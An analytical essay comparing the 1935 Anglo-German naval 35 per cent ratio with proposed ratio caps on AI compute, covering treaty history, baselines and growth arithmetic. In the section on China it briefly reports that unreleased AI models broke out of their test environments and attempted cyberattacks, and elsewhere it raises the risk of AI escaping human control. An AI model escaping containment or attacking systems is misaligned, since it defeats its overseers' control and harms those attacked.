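# The 35 per cent Anglo-German naval limit of 1935 and ratio caps on AI developers

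## The 1935 agreement and what a ratio cap is

In the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of June 1935, Germany agreed to keep the total tonnage of its navy at or below 35 per cent of the tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies. The agreement had no end date, but Germany renounced it in April 1939, four months before the Second World War began.

The agreement is an unusually clear example of a ratio cap, a rule that one party's forces or resources may not exceed a fixed percentage of another's. US officials and legislators have recently put such caps into rules and proposed rules on selling AI chips to China. A similar cap might one day hold rival AI developers to an agreed ratio. Whether it could do so depends on what the percentage is, what is counted, who counts it, and how a party can withdraw, all of which the naval case illustrates.

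Before 1935, the Treaty of Versailles of 1919 formally limited the German navy. According to *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, the US State Department's annotated edition of the treaty's naval articles, Germany could keep six battleships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats, with no submarines and no more than 15,000 naval personnel. It could build new warships only as replacements, limited to 10,000 tons for an armoured ship and 800 tons for a destroyer, and could replace a battleship only after twenty years. The edition also notes that Germany had been building a navy for several years regardless of the treaty. The 1935 agreement therefore replaced a limit that had already begun to fail.

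The agreement was an exchange of notes, a kind of treaty in which one government writes a letter and the other writes back to confirm it. The text is in the Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935). Samuel Hoare, the British foreign secretary, set out the German proposal with seven explanations of how to apply it. Joachim von Ribbentrop, Hitler's envoy, confirmed the same day that Hoare had stated it correctly. Both called the agreement "permanent and definite". The treaty record in UK Parliament's *Exchange of Notes* (1935) lists only Germany and the United Kingdom as parties. The naval articles of the Treaty of Versailles technically remained in force for its other signatories.

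The main dates are these:

- 1919: The Treaty of Versailles restricts the German navy to a short list of ships.
- 6 February 1922: Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy sign the Washington Naval Treaty, with a ratio of 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 for their largest warships and aircraft carriers.
- December 1934: Japan gives notice that it will leave the naval treaties at the end of 1936.
- 4 June 1935: Anglo-German talks open in London, by the dating in the US State Department's *The Anglo-German Naval Agreement, June 18, 1935*.
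- 18 June 1935: Hoare and Ribbentrop exchange notes.
- 17 July 1937: A second Anglo-German agreement adds qualitative limits (limits on the size or guns of a single ship) and an exchange of information about new construction.
- 28 April 1939: Hitler tells the Reichstag that Germany is denouncing the 1935 agreement, that is, formally declaring itself no longer bound. The memorandum from the German government (1939) bears the previous day's date.

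### Ratio caps, absolute caps and thresholds

A ratio cap has a simple formula:

A = r × B

Here A is the allowance, the most that the capped party may have, r is the ratio, and B is the baseline, the quantity the ratio multiplies. In 1935 Germany was the capped party and the British Commonwealth was the reference party, whose size sets the limit. The ratio was 0.35 and the baseline was the Commonwealth's tonnage.

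Suppose the Commonwealth has 1,000,000 tons of warships. Germany may have 350,000. If Britain builds another 200,000 tons, the German allowance rises by 70,000 tons to 420,000 without any renegotiation. If Britain instead scraps 200,000 tons, the allowance drops to 280,000, and a German fleet of 350,000 tons would be over its limit without having added any ships.

The formula limits the ratio between the two fleets but not their total size. Together they may reach (1 + r)B, which is 1.35 times whatever size the reference party chooses. At that limit, the gap between them is (1 − r)B, which widens in tons as both fleets grow. In the example, it grows from 650,000 to 780,000 tons when Britain builds, while the ratio stays at 35 per cent.

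An absolute cap limits a party to a fixed amount, whatever anyone else has. Versailles imposed one when it limited Germany to twelve destroyers, however many Britain launched. Which cap a negotiator should want depends on what the negotiator fears. A ratio cap directly protects a government that fears being overtaken, because the order of strength is part of the rule. It does very little for someone who fears the technology itself and thinks that a sufficiently capable AI system could escape human control. An absolute cap is better for that worry, because a ratio cap lets both parties grow without limit as long as the reference party keeps growing, and the most dangerous system may well belong to the reference party.

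Most proposals for international agreements on AI use fixed amounts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, surveyed eight of them and found that they set limits as quantities of computing, with no ratios between parties. The usual word for these limits is "threshold", which has two senses. A strict threshold is an absolute cap on an activity, because the agreement prohibits the activity above that level. Above a regulated threshold, a developer may go ahead but takes on duties, such as getting a licence or accepting monitoring. A regulated threshold does not by itself limit size, so a developer that accepts the duties can grow as large as it likes. The word is best kept for this second sense, because a rule that imposes duties at some size is easily mistaken for a rule that stops growth there.

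### Compute: the stock and the training run

All these proposals limit compute, the computing power developers use to train and run AI systems. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a Washington policy organisation, told a US House committee that compute is the most important single input to winning the AI race (*Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, 2026). He was arguing for American advantage, but people who want to slow AI down focus on compute for similar reasons.

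One such argument is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a commentary. According to the commentary, recent advances in AI have come mainly from putting more computation into training, and the number of operations is relatively easy to define and measure. A regulator would also have few places to watch because few firms make the hardware, whereas talent and ideas have no comparable bottleneck. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that only ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines.

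Compute is still a proxy for what AI systems can do, which is what people care about. The same commentary concedes that nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before it is trained. Naval negotiators had a milder version of this problem, since tonnage was not a direct measure of fighting power either.

"Compute" can refer to two quantities, and a ratio cap has to choose between them. A compute stock is all the AI chips a party holds, weighted by their performance. Its natural unit is a speed, operations per second. (US export rules use a related measure called total processing performance, or TPP, which also weighs the length of the numbers a chip handles.) Training compute is the total number of operations that go into making one AI system, and its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. The two are connected roughly as follows:

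training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, work at 40 per cent of their top speed for 100 days (about 8.6 million seconds), the run uses about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Half as many chips would need 200 days to do the same amount of computation.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of limit. A FLOP cap restricts the total operations a developer may use in a period of time, while a hardware cap restricts the chip capacity it may hold. The 1935 ratio was like a hardware cap because it limited the fleet Germany could have but not how far or how often Germany could sail it.

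The choice matters because a ratio between stocks does not carry over to individual training runs. A capped party might have exactly 35 per cent of the reference party's stock and put all of it into one training run, while the reference party, which has customers to serve, puts a quarter of its chips into its largest run. If the two runs last equally long and use the chips equally well, the capped party's run is 0.35 ÷ 0.25, or 1.4 times, the size of the reference party's. The capped party has kept to the ratio throughout, though it has no chips left for anything else while the run lasts.

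### States and companies

"AI developers" can mean states or companies, and a ratio cap would be a different instrument for each. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He treats coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments as a separate and harder step.

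The most obvious pair of states for a ratio cap is the United States and China, and the cap would apply to the total compute held by every company and agency in each country. The naval comparison is already strained here, because each government in 1935 ordered and owned its own warships, whereas private companies own much of the compute. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI that traced more than three quarters of the world's frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. A government that accepted a ratio would first have to find a way to impose it on its own companies.

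Companies could in principle adopt a ratio among themselves, such as a rule that no developer's stock may exceed some percentage of the largest developer's. But competition law exists to prevent this kind of agreement between competitors to restrict their own growth, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. The reference party would also change whenever another developer took the lead, whereas in 1935 everybody knew which navy was bigger and expected it to stay so for years.

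Neither kind of agreement exists. The ratios that do appear in AI policy are unilateral. A US export rule of January 2026, as summarised by the law firm Pillsbury, limits total shipments of a covered chip to China and Macau to 50 per cent of the shipments to customers in the United States. In a letter of August 2025, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), came closest to the naval formula by proposing to use export licences to hold China's aggregate compute to 10 per cent of the American total. His later bill drops that target and ties exports to the performance of the best chips China can make at scale. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* likewise recommends that US policy aim for a "fixed, favorable compute advantage". China has agreed to none of this and has no obligation to comply with the percentages.

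Neither of the agreements on AI that the United States and China reached in autumn 2026 concerns how much compute anyone has. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the two countries agreed in September on a dialogue about advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the two presidents agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI.

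Among companies, the nearest candidate for a ratio cap is the accord that six AI firms signed with President Trump at the end of September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI systems' ability to build their own successors. These would restrict how fast a developer moves without tying its size to a rival's.

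One reason for the absence may be unwillingness. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and a fixed ratio below 100 per cent would do that. Germany proposed such a ratio itself and agreed to it in 1935, so the case is unusual enough to be worth studying.

### Three conditions, each with a qualification

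Naval treaties already come up in the AI debate, mostly as a warning. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, a think-tank commentary, uses them to illustrate two ways an agreement can fail. One party may leave openly and build while the others stay bound, or it may stay in and cheat. Germany's conduct after 1935 had elements of both.

The more favourable reading of the 1935 agreement usually rests on three partly true claims: that tonnage was observable, that the two sides shared a baseline, and that either side could leave on its own. An AI agreement might lack these conditions.

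The treaty measured ships by standard displacement, which is a ship's weight when ready for sea but without fuel and reserve boiler water. A battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide once finished, but an observer could count hulls and guns without learning a ship's displacement. Germany understated the figure for its largest ships.

Both governments accepted the British fleet as the baseline, so Britain's decisions about its own ships raised or lowered the German allowance. German building had no effect on what Britain could have. The notes also expressly barred Germany from claiming a higher percentage simply because France or the Soviet Union was building ships.

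The notes contained no exit clause. If exceptional building by other powers violently upset the general balance, Germany could invite Britain to examine the situation, and the ratio would stand unless the two governments agreed otherwise. Germany did not use this procedure in 1939. It argued in a memorandum that British policy had already deprived the agreement of its basis. The British government's *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum* (1939) stated that the agreement had "no provision for unilateral denunciation" and that the two sides could change or end it only by consulting each other. The wording of the notes strongly supported the British position, but Britain replied only in late June, eight weeks after Germany had left the agreement.

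## Why Britain and Germany settled on 35 per cent

Hitler chose the figure of 35 per cent, and Germany never moved from it. From April 1933, a few months after becoming chancellor, he wanted a German navy one third the size of Britain's. By the time he made a formal offer in November 1934, the proportion had risen to 35 per cent. Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the German navy, thought this too low and wanted parity with France, but Hitler overruled him.

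The French numbers support Raeder. The Washington treaty allowed France 175,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and Britain 525,000. That is a third, or 35 per cent in the usual shorthand of 1.75 to 5. Whether or not Hitler had this in mind, his figure matched the French share of the largest ships. But no treaty limited the number of French cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and France had built many. In June 1935 the French navy minister, François Piétri, put his whole fleet at 54 per cent of the British one, counting ships still under construction, according to *Bigger French Fleet* (1935), an agency report from Paris. A German fleet at 35 per cent would be about two thirds the size of the French one.

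In January 1935 the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, planned for a much smaller German fleet than 35 per cent would allow. *Brytyjsko-niemiecki układ morski z 18 czerwca 1935 roku* (Szudarek 2017), a Polish study of the British and German documents, describes the plan. It would have raised Germany's absolute cap from the 108,000 tons set at Versailles to 178,000 tons until 1942, with separate limits for each class of ship, including seven light cruisers, no heavy cruisers and 5,000 tons of submarines. The ratio was a German idea, and in May Robert Craigie, the Foreign Office's naval expert, still hoped to avoid it by having the two countries exchange building programmes for 1937 to 1942.

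Szudarek puts the fleet that Germany could build under the ratio at 420,500 tons, which implies a Commonwealth total of about 1.2 million. Measured against that total, the three figures compare like this:

| Limit | Tons | Share of Commonwealth tonnage |
|---|---|---|
| Versailles | 108,000 | 9 per cent |
| Admiralty plan, January 1935 | 178,000 | 15 per cent |
| Hitler's offer | 420,500 | 35 per cent |

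Germany therefore got almost four times its old allowance and more than twice what the Admiralty had planned to concede. On the day the talks opened, the Auckland Star (1935) reported that 35 per cent would allow Germany a navy three or four times the size of its existing one.

### Why the Admiralty could live with the number

The Admiralty would have preferred a lower ratio, but it advised the government that 35 per cent was the most Britain could accept for any European power. Its experts thought Germany could not reach that ratio before 1942, so the concession would do Britain little harm for seven years.

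The Admiralty also wanted a fleet that could face Germany and Japan at the same time, and it calculated that it could still have one with Germany at 35 per cent. The Washington treaty limited Japan to 60 per cent of Britain's strength in capital ships, so the German and Japanese fleets together could reach 95 per cent. That margin was thin, and it depended on a treaty that Japan had already given notice it would leave.

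Japan was another reason for the hurry. In May 1935 the Japanese government told Britain it would not attend another naval conference until the European powers had settled limits among themselves. Bolton Eyres-Monsell, the minister in charge of the Admiralty, had been pressing for direct talks with Germany since February. He argued that they would help Britain prepare for the conference and protect its position in the Far East if the conference failed. He also expected Germany to accept limits more readily than other countries because it was not a naval power.

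The diplomats were less keen. Hitler first named the figure to Eric Phipps, the British ambassador in Berlin, on 27 November 1934, and Phipps thought it excessive because Germany had no colonies to justify such a fleet. Craigie supported talks but expected to bargain the number down. Szudarek shows from the German embassy's reports that Berlin knew the Admiralty and the Foreign Office disagreed. Hitler had good reason to think that the Admiralty would do the persuading for him if he held out.

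Evidence of German bad faith did not deter the British either. On 12 April 1935 the German navy gave them its building plans for the year but left out twelve submarines, which it admitted to on 25 April. Britain protested but kept asking for a date for talks.

### The talks of June 1935

The British had planned a technical exchange of views, and meant to prolong the talks without definitely refusing if the Germans raised the 35 per cent again. When the talks began on Tuesday 4 June, Ribbentrop announced that Britain must accept the 35 per cent as unalterable by the end of the week, or his delegation would go home and Germany would build whatever it liked. John Simon, still foreign secretary, replied that it was not usual to make such conditions at the beginning of a negotiation, and walked out.

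This resistance lasted a day. On 5 June the naval staff wrote a memorandum in favour of accepting Ribbentrop's condition, the British delegates also recommended accepting it, and Simon took the question to the Cabinet. That afternoon a small group of senior ministers decided to continue the talks, which meant accepting the condition. Simon told the Germans on 6 June and asked in return that the ratio apply to each class of warship as well as to the total.

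The ministers compared the offer with the fleet they thought Germany would build if they refused. Without a deal, only the German economy would limit that fleet. The delegates warned that Hitler would withdraw the offer and build to a higher level, and that Britain might then regret missing the chance. Many people outside government thought the same. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1935) welcomed the agreement, arguing that each time a German offer of arms limitation was refused, the next one was higher. In 1934, for example, Hitler had asked for an army of 300,000 men, and France turned him down. In March 1935 he announced one of 550,000.

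The example is less convincing for ships. A government can conscript an army in months, but the Admiralty estimated that Germany would need until 1942 just to reach 35 per cent. Germany could not have carried out a threat to build beyond that until about the middle of the 1940s. When Hermann Göring threatened in 1938 to match the full size of the British fleet, the Admiralty and the Foreign Office told the British ambassador that this was clearly a bluff, since Germany was short of raw materials and foreign currency and Britain would be building too. They could have said something similar in 1935. But they still thought a German attempt at parity would eventually be dangerous, and Britain's own building programme was much smaller in 1935.

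Britain also had nothing to threaten Germany with, because the government had ruled out both sanctions and a preventive war. It had hoped to get something in return for consenting to German rearmament, but Hitler announced in March that he was rearming anyway, and the consent lost most of its value. Ernle Chatfield, the navy's professional head in 1935, wrote in 1942 that Britain had made the agreement because it lacked the strength to stop the Germans from building.

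On 7 June the Foreign Office sent the United States, Japan, France and Italy a secret note about the offer and asked for their observations within a few days. The American ambassador sent the text home in a telegram, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State* (1935). By then Germany had offered the terms on permanence and third countries that went into the final notes, and had agreed in principle to apply the ratio class by class. It gave way on almost everything except the 35 per cent figure. Bingham added that the British had already accepted informally, whatever the continental powers might answer, and were delaying the formal reply only for tactical reasons.

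The two sides exchanged drafts on 15 June and signed on 18 June. When a member of Parliament later asked whether the Germans had set a time limit for signing, Anthony Eden, answering for the Foreign Office, said they had not (Hansard, 1935). Ribbentrop's deadline had applied only to the 35 per cent figure.

### What each government thought it was buying

Britain's official motive appears in the notes published by the Foreign Office, where Hoare described the main purpose of the talks as preparing a general conference on naval limitation. Britain achieved part of this aim. The conference met in London in December 1935, and after Japan walked out, Britain, the United States and France signed a treaty in March 1936 that set qualitative limits but no ratios.

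The Foreign Office saw the agreement as the start of a general settlement with Germany. It especially wanted an air pact, because it feared bombing much more than German battleships. An election was coming, and ministers did not want to be seen rejecting an offer to disarm. They also thought Germany's behaviour under the agreement would test Hitler's intentions. Robert Vansittart, the Foreign Office's senior official, did not trust the Germans but thought it better to have something from them in writing for a while. Neville Chamberlain, then the finance minister, told his sister that the agreement "looks so good as to make one suspicious".

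Hitler thought the limit would secure Britain's acquiescence in Europe. In *Mein Kampf* he had criticised the Kaiser's government for antagonising Britain with a large fleet, and proposed to renounce naval rivalry in exchange for an alliance. Britain would remain dominant at sea, and Germany would be free to expand in the east. He called the day of the signing the happiest of his life. In its memorandum of April 1939, the German government said it had made the offer in the firm conviction that another war with Britain was excluded "for all time".

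The notes did not promise Germany a free hand. Chamberlain, by then prime minister, told the Cabinet in May 1939 that Britain had never given such an understanding, and that he had learned only the previous September that Hitler believed it had. Each side had therefore attached a political hope to the number that did not appear in the text. German diplomats saw a more limited gain, and the Polish ambassador in Berlin reported that officials there regarded the agreement as a way out of isolation. Britain, France and Italy had jointly condemned German rearmament at Stresa in April 1935, but two months later Britain signed a treaty legalising it.

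Historians disagree about how to judge the British. Donald Cameron Watt, writing in 1956 before the archives opened, saw several motives and offered only an interim judgement. Hall (1976), in *The Foreign Policy-Making Process in Britain, 1934–1935*, had access to the Cabinet papers. He thought Watt had understood most of the complexity, and traced the Admiralty's interest mainly to fear of Japan. He was answering harsher accounts, such as Charles Bloch's claim that Britain meant to double-cross France and Éva Haraszti's that the agreement was the first act of appeasement. Hoerber (2009), in *Psychology and Reasoning in the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, 1935–1939*, argues that historians have neglected the later changes to the agreement and the reasons for its end. On Hoerber's reading, Britain was following its general policy of limiting navies by treaty and bringing Germany back as an equal,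 while Hitler was taking a first step towards a racial alliance that never formed.

Joseph Maiolo, who studies the Admiralty, gives its planners more credit. In December 1934 Edward King, the navy's director of plans, concluded that the most dangerous German fleet would be one of submarines, cruisers and small battleships built to raid merchant shipping. He thought a smaller copy of the Royal Navy, with the same proportion of each class of ship, would be the easiest to defeat. Maiolo sees the 35 per cent ratio as a real strategic gain because it applied to each class separately, which pushed Germany towards building the fleet that King thought easiest to defeat.

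Maiolo's account explains why the Admiralty was content with the agreement, but not why Britain conceded more than twice the tonnage it had planned in January. Britain's weak alternatives explain that better. Once ministers had ruled out every way of stopping German naval building, they could give Germany no reason to accept less than it asked for.

### The French objection

According to *France Displeased* (1935), a cable quoting *The Times*, France replied to the British note that Britain had no authority to accept a percentage contrary to the peace treaty, and that France no longer considered itself bound by the existing ratios. A week later the naval committee of the French parliament declared unanimously that France was free to build as it thought fit.

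France was legally right, because the Treaty of Versailles still bound Germany to its other signatories. Eyres-Monsell called the question academic, since Germany was already breaking the treaty. In July, Craigie drafted a legal defence to present to the French, but it caused arguments inside the Foreign Office, and the ambassador in Paris advised against handing it over.

Craigie had a better case on security. He told the Americans that France would have about 30 per cent more tonnage than Germany, counting only ships that had not passed their replacement age. Piétri's figure, which put the French fleet at 54 per cent of the British, implies a larger advantage of more than 50 per cent because it included ships under construction. On either count, the ratio left France well ahead as long as it kept building.

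France's complaint about the bargain did more harm. In February, Britain and France had agreed to revise the military clauses of Versailles only in exchange for German concessions, including a return to the League of Nations and membership of several regional security pacts. In June, Britain gave away the naval clauses alone. The French note reached the ambassador in Paris on 17 June and the Foreign Office on the 18th, the day of the signing. Eden went to Paris to repair relations and reported that none of his arguments would change French minds. France then refused to negotiate an air pact unless the other pacts and a limit on armies were negotiated with it. Britain agreed, and the air pact it had wanted so much was never concluded.

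### Japan's 60 per cent

The Washington treaty is the other well-known case of a country accepting less than parity. The Americans proposed the 5:5:3 ratio, and Japan asked for 70 per cent instead of 60. Its naval planners believed that a fleet defending its home waters needed about 70 per cent of the attacker's strength to have a good chance of winning.

Japan accepted 60 when the United States and Britain agreed to build no new fortifications or naval bases on most of their islands in the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. The exchange was sensible because a fleet loses strength as it gets further from its bases. Without new bases, the Americans could not use their full 100 near Japan, and the Japanese 60 would count for more. The American delegates also knew that Tokyo had allowed its delegation to fall back to 60, because American codebreakers had secretly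 read its telegrams.

Many Japanese officers never accepted the lower figure. At the London conference of 1930 Japan got about 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers and parity in submarines, but the agreement still caused a political crisis at home. In 1934 Japan demanded the same upper limit for all three navies. Britain and the United States refused, and in December Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. The ratio had lasted longer than Germany's would, but Japan had come to see it as an insult.

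### When a weaker party accepts less

A government offered a smaller share will compare it with the share it could reach without a deal, and then look at what else it gets. Suppose its present share is s, the proposed ratio is r, and its share would otherwise grow by a fraction g each year. The cap starts to bind after this many years:

T = ln(r ÷ s) / ln(1 + g)

Germany's starting share, s, was about 9 per cent, based on its Versailles allowance, and its cap, r, was 35 per cent. Reaching the cap in seven years would mean increasing its share by about 21 per cent a year. Until then the agreement required no sacrifice in total tonnage, and it immediately made German building respectable. For Japan, T, the time until the cap applied, was zero. Japan had to scrap or abandon ships it was already building, so it wanted something in return and got the ban on fortifications. Without a deal it also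 faced a race against the much larger American economy.

The formula leaves out how much a country cares about the thing being limited. The German navy came third in Hitler's rearmament, behind the army and the air force, and his main ambitions were on land, so he could accept a low limit on ships. Japan depended on its navy for its ambitions in the Pacific, and it resented its limit even though its share was much larger than Germany's.

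### Would China accept a ratio?

Goldstein and Salib wrote after unreleased models had broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks, and several heads of AI companies had then called for a slower pace. They expect China to reject permanent second place, so they argue that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. If the threat made China expect to fall further behind without an agreement, a given limit would look better to it.

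Britain had no such threat to make in 1935, which is largely why it accepted Germany's terms. The United States has one, because it controls much of what China needs to build up its compute. But the threat may weaken with use. A country that expects its supplies to be cut has a strong reason to make its own chips, and the more it can make, the better it will do without a deal.

Chinese statements from September 2026 support the first half of the argument. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the American debate about AI danger "fear-mongering", and that many in China took the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who said that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. The article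 appeared in the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, so it is good evidence of the official line and weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders might accept in private. Nobody had offered China a ratio, and these statements were responses to calls for a slowdown, which would tend to freeze the gap where it was.

A ratio well above China's present share would give it room to grow. If China had a tenth of the American compute stock and the two governments agreed on 35 per cent, China could more than triple its share before reaching the limit. That would take about three years if its share grew by half each year. A ratio of 10 per cent, the target in Moolenaar's 2025 letter, would leave it no room. The German precedent is relevant only to the higher figure, and only if the United States lets China reach it. Britain stopped objecting to German warship building in 1935, and the United States would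 similarly have to relax its export controls until China got to the agreed level.

That would be a lot for an American government to concede. It would be helping China to close most of the gap in return for a promise to stop, and it would have to believe that China could reach 35 per cent or more anyway, as Britain believed Germany could. If American officials think that controls can hold China at 10 per cent, while Chinese officials expect to reach 60 per cent with their own chips, no ratio will suit both.

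China's position also looks more like Japan's than Germany's. Hitler gave up parity in naval power, which he regarded as Britain's business. Neither the American nor the Chinese government regards AI as the other's business, and if China accepted 35 per cent to gain a few years' growth, it would have strong reason to reopen the question once it reached that limit. The two governments could try to prevent this by agreeing on a ratio that rises on fixed dates. A ratio that rose to 100 per cent would answer Goldstein and Salib's objection about permanent second place, but the stronger party would lose the lasting lead that makes a ratio attractive to it.

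## What the percentage is a percentage of

The notes defined the baseline for Germany's 35 per cent in two ways. While a treaty limited the tonnage of the Commonwealth's navies, paragraph 2(a) gave Germany 35 per cent of that treaty tonnage. Without such a treaty, Germany could have 35 per cent of the Commonwealth's actual tonnage. The second definition replaced the first after eighteen months.

### From treaty tonnage to actual tonnage

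The first baseline came from the Washington treaty, which limited capital ships and aircraft carriers, and the London treaty of 1930, which limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

| Class | Treaty | Commonwealth limit (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | Washington, 1922 | 525,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | Washington, 1922 | 135,000 |
| Cruisers | London, 1930 | 339,000 |
| Destroyers | London, 1930 | 150,000 |
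| Submarines | London, 1930 | 52,700 |
| Total | | 1,201,700 |

Germany's allowance was a share of the tonnage Britain was entitled to, including tonnage Britain had not used. Thirty-five per cent of that total is 420,595 tons, almost exactly the 420,500 that Szudarek gives for the German fleet. Britain's fifteen capital ships came to about 475,000 tons, some 50,000 below the limit, but Germany could still take 35 per cent of the full 525,000.

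As long as the treaty totals held, the ratio also worked as an absolute cap. Britain was limited to 1,201,700 tons, so Germany was limited to 420,595 and the two fleets together to about 1.62 million.

The totals lapsed on 31 December 1936, when Japan's withdrawal took effect, and the London treaty of March 1936 did not replace them. Germany had prepared for a general treaty without ratios by agreeing, in paragraph 2(b), not to insist on including its own, provided the treaty gave it "full guarantees that this ratio can be maintained". Germany evidently regarded the 35 per cent as an entitlement as well as a limit. The ratio continued between Britain and Germany alone, and its baseline became the Commonwealth's actual tonnage.

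A limit based on actual tonnage is hard to plan around, because a large warship takes years to build. Britain began the battleship *King George V* on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaties lapsed, and the ship entered service in December 1940. If Germany had waited until then to start building the extra tonnage this allowed, its own ship would have been ready in about 1944. To have 35 per cent of the British fleet's tonnage on a given date, Germany had to know years earlier how big that fleet would be.

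Britain gave Germany forecasts of British naval strength at the end of 1942 and 1943. The British government later explained that they were meant only to "allow Germany to make full use of her 1935 quota", and it cancelled them in June 1939 because Germany had left the agreement. Until then, the forecasts were the practical baseline for German planning, although the 1935 notes did not mention them.

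A wrong forecast could put Germany over 35 per cent without anyone cheating. Suppose Britain predicted a fleet of 1.5 million tons and Germany built the full 525,000 tons this allowed. If British shipyards fell behind and the fleet reached only 1.4 million tons, Germany would have 37.5 per cent. The notes did not specify which side should correct this, or how soon. They provided for adjustments only where a class's allowance did not divide evenly into whole ships.

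The same problem would be worse for compute, because a modest error in forecasting growth could move the ratio much further than a late battleship could. A country can install chips much faster than it can build a battleship, but factories and power supplies still take years, so a capped party would want a forecast. According to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, American compute has historically grown about threefold a year. Suppose the United States forecast that its stock would triple in each of the next two years, making it nine times as large, and China prepared to have 35 per cent of that. If the American stock grew by only two and a half times a year, it would be 6.25 times as large, and China would end up with 50 per cent.

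### Building by other countries

Under paragraph 2(c), naval building by countries outside the agreement did not change the ratio. Germany was entitled to ask Britain for a review only in response to "abnormal and exceptional construction", measured against the balance "normally maintained in the past". The notes gave no figure for how much building would count.

The clause protected the percentage from outsiders but not the baseline. If Japan built more ships and Britain built more in reply, the German allowance rose, although Germany had nothing to do with the quarrel. The effect on Britain could be large. Suppose Britain wanted a fleet equal to those of Japan and Germany combined, and Germany always built up to its limit. Writing J for the Japanese fleet, Britain would need:

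B = J + rB, so B = J ÷ (1 − r)

At a ratio of 35 per cent, every 100,000 tons that Japan added would require about 154,000 more British tons, 100,000 to match Japan and 54,000 to match the German ships that the British increase permitted. The requirement grows with the ratio, and at 50 per cent Britain would need two more tons for each one Japan added.

In 1935 there was a real possibility that the German allowance would grow, because it was a percentage of Britain's worldwide fleet and Japan was about to leave the naval treaties. The Washington and London totals limited both Japan and Britain while they lasted. When they lapsed, both countries were free to build more, and the German allowance could grow with the British fleet.

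The later naval treaties handled outsiders differently. The London treaty of 1936 and the Anglo-German agreement of 1937 limited the size and guns of individual ships, and both contained escalator clauses. If a country outside the treaty built a ship above the limits, a party could depart from them as far as it thought its security required. It had to tell the other parties what it intended and why, and consult them about keeping the departure small, but it did not need their consent.

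The parties soon used the escalator clause, which let them keep the treaty in force while raising its limit. Japan, which was outside the treaty, refused to say whether it was building battleships above the limit of 35,000 tons, so in June 1938 Britain, France and the United States raised the limit to 45,000. Britain and Germany changed their 1937 agreement to match. Japan was in fact building the *Yamato*, which was well over even the new limit.

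The ratio could hold even where the escalator gave way. The 1937 agreement let Germany add to its heavy cruisers, the kind with 8-inch guns, in certain circumstances. As the British government pointed out in 1939, Germany could in practice have no more than five, because its 35 per cent quota had room for no others. (The old treaty limit on British ships of this kind was 146,800 tons, and 35 per cent of that is 51,380, or five ships of 10,000 tons.)

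An American-Chinese ratio on compute would also leave other countries outside the agreement. A third country might build enough data centres to worry one of the parties, or it might rent chips to Chinese companies, giving them compute not counted in China's own stock. If the ratio held whatever third countries did, as in 1935, a capped party that felt threatened by one would have to leave the agreement or ask permission to grow. An escalator clause would let it respond without leaving, but a single uncooperative country with enough chips could then loosen the limits. The escalator seems the better choice if outsiders are few and depend on the parties for chips, because the parties could then keep the outsiders' stocks small and would rarely need the clause.

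### An order of strength with no ceiling

After 1936 the Anglo-German ratio no longer came with a ceiling on total tonnage. If Britain doubled its fleet, the joint maximum of (1 + r)B doubled too. Starting from the old treaty totals, the two countries could have gone from a combined 1.62 million tons to 3.24 million without breaking any rule. Britain would still have had nearly three times the German tonnage, which was all the ratio guaranteed.

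Compute grows much faster than navies. If the American stock of compute triples each year, it will be 27 times its present size in three years. A rule that held China to 10 per cent would then allow it 2.7 times as much compute as the United States has now. The two countries' combined stock would grow from 1.1 to almost 30 times the present American stock, and China would still be complying with the rule.

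This growth is the problem for anyone who fears the technology itself. Suppose AI became dangerous at a level of ability that required ten times the compute the United States now has. If its compute tripled every year, the United States would reach that level in just over two years, and a cap on China would not delay it. The cap would delay China by a margin that depends on the growth rate, but in this case the harm would come from the first system to reach that level.

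But a ratio cap lets the reference party slow both countries by slowing itself. If the United States stopped adding chips when China was already at its limit, China would have to stop too. Without a ratio, an American pause would let China catch up, which is a common argument against pausing. A government that wanted to slow down but feared being overtaken would have good reason to want a ratio cap.

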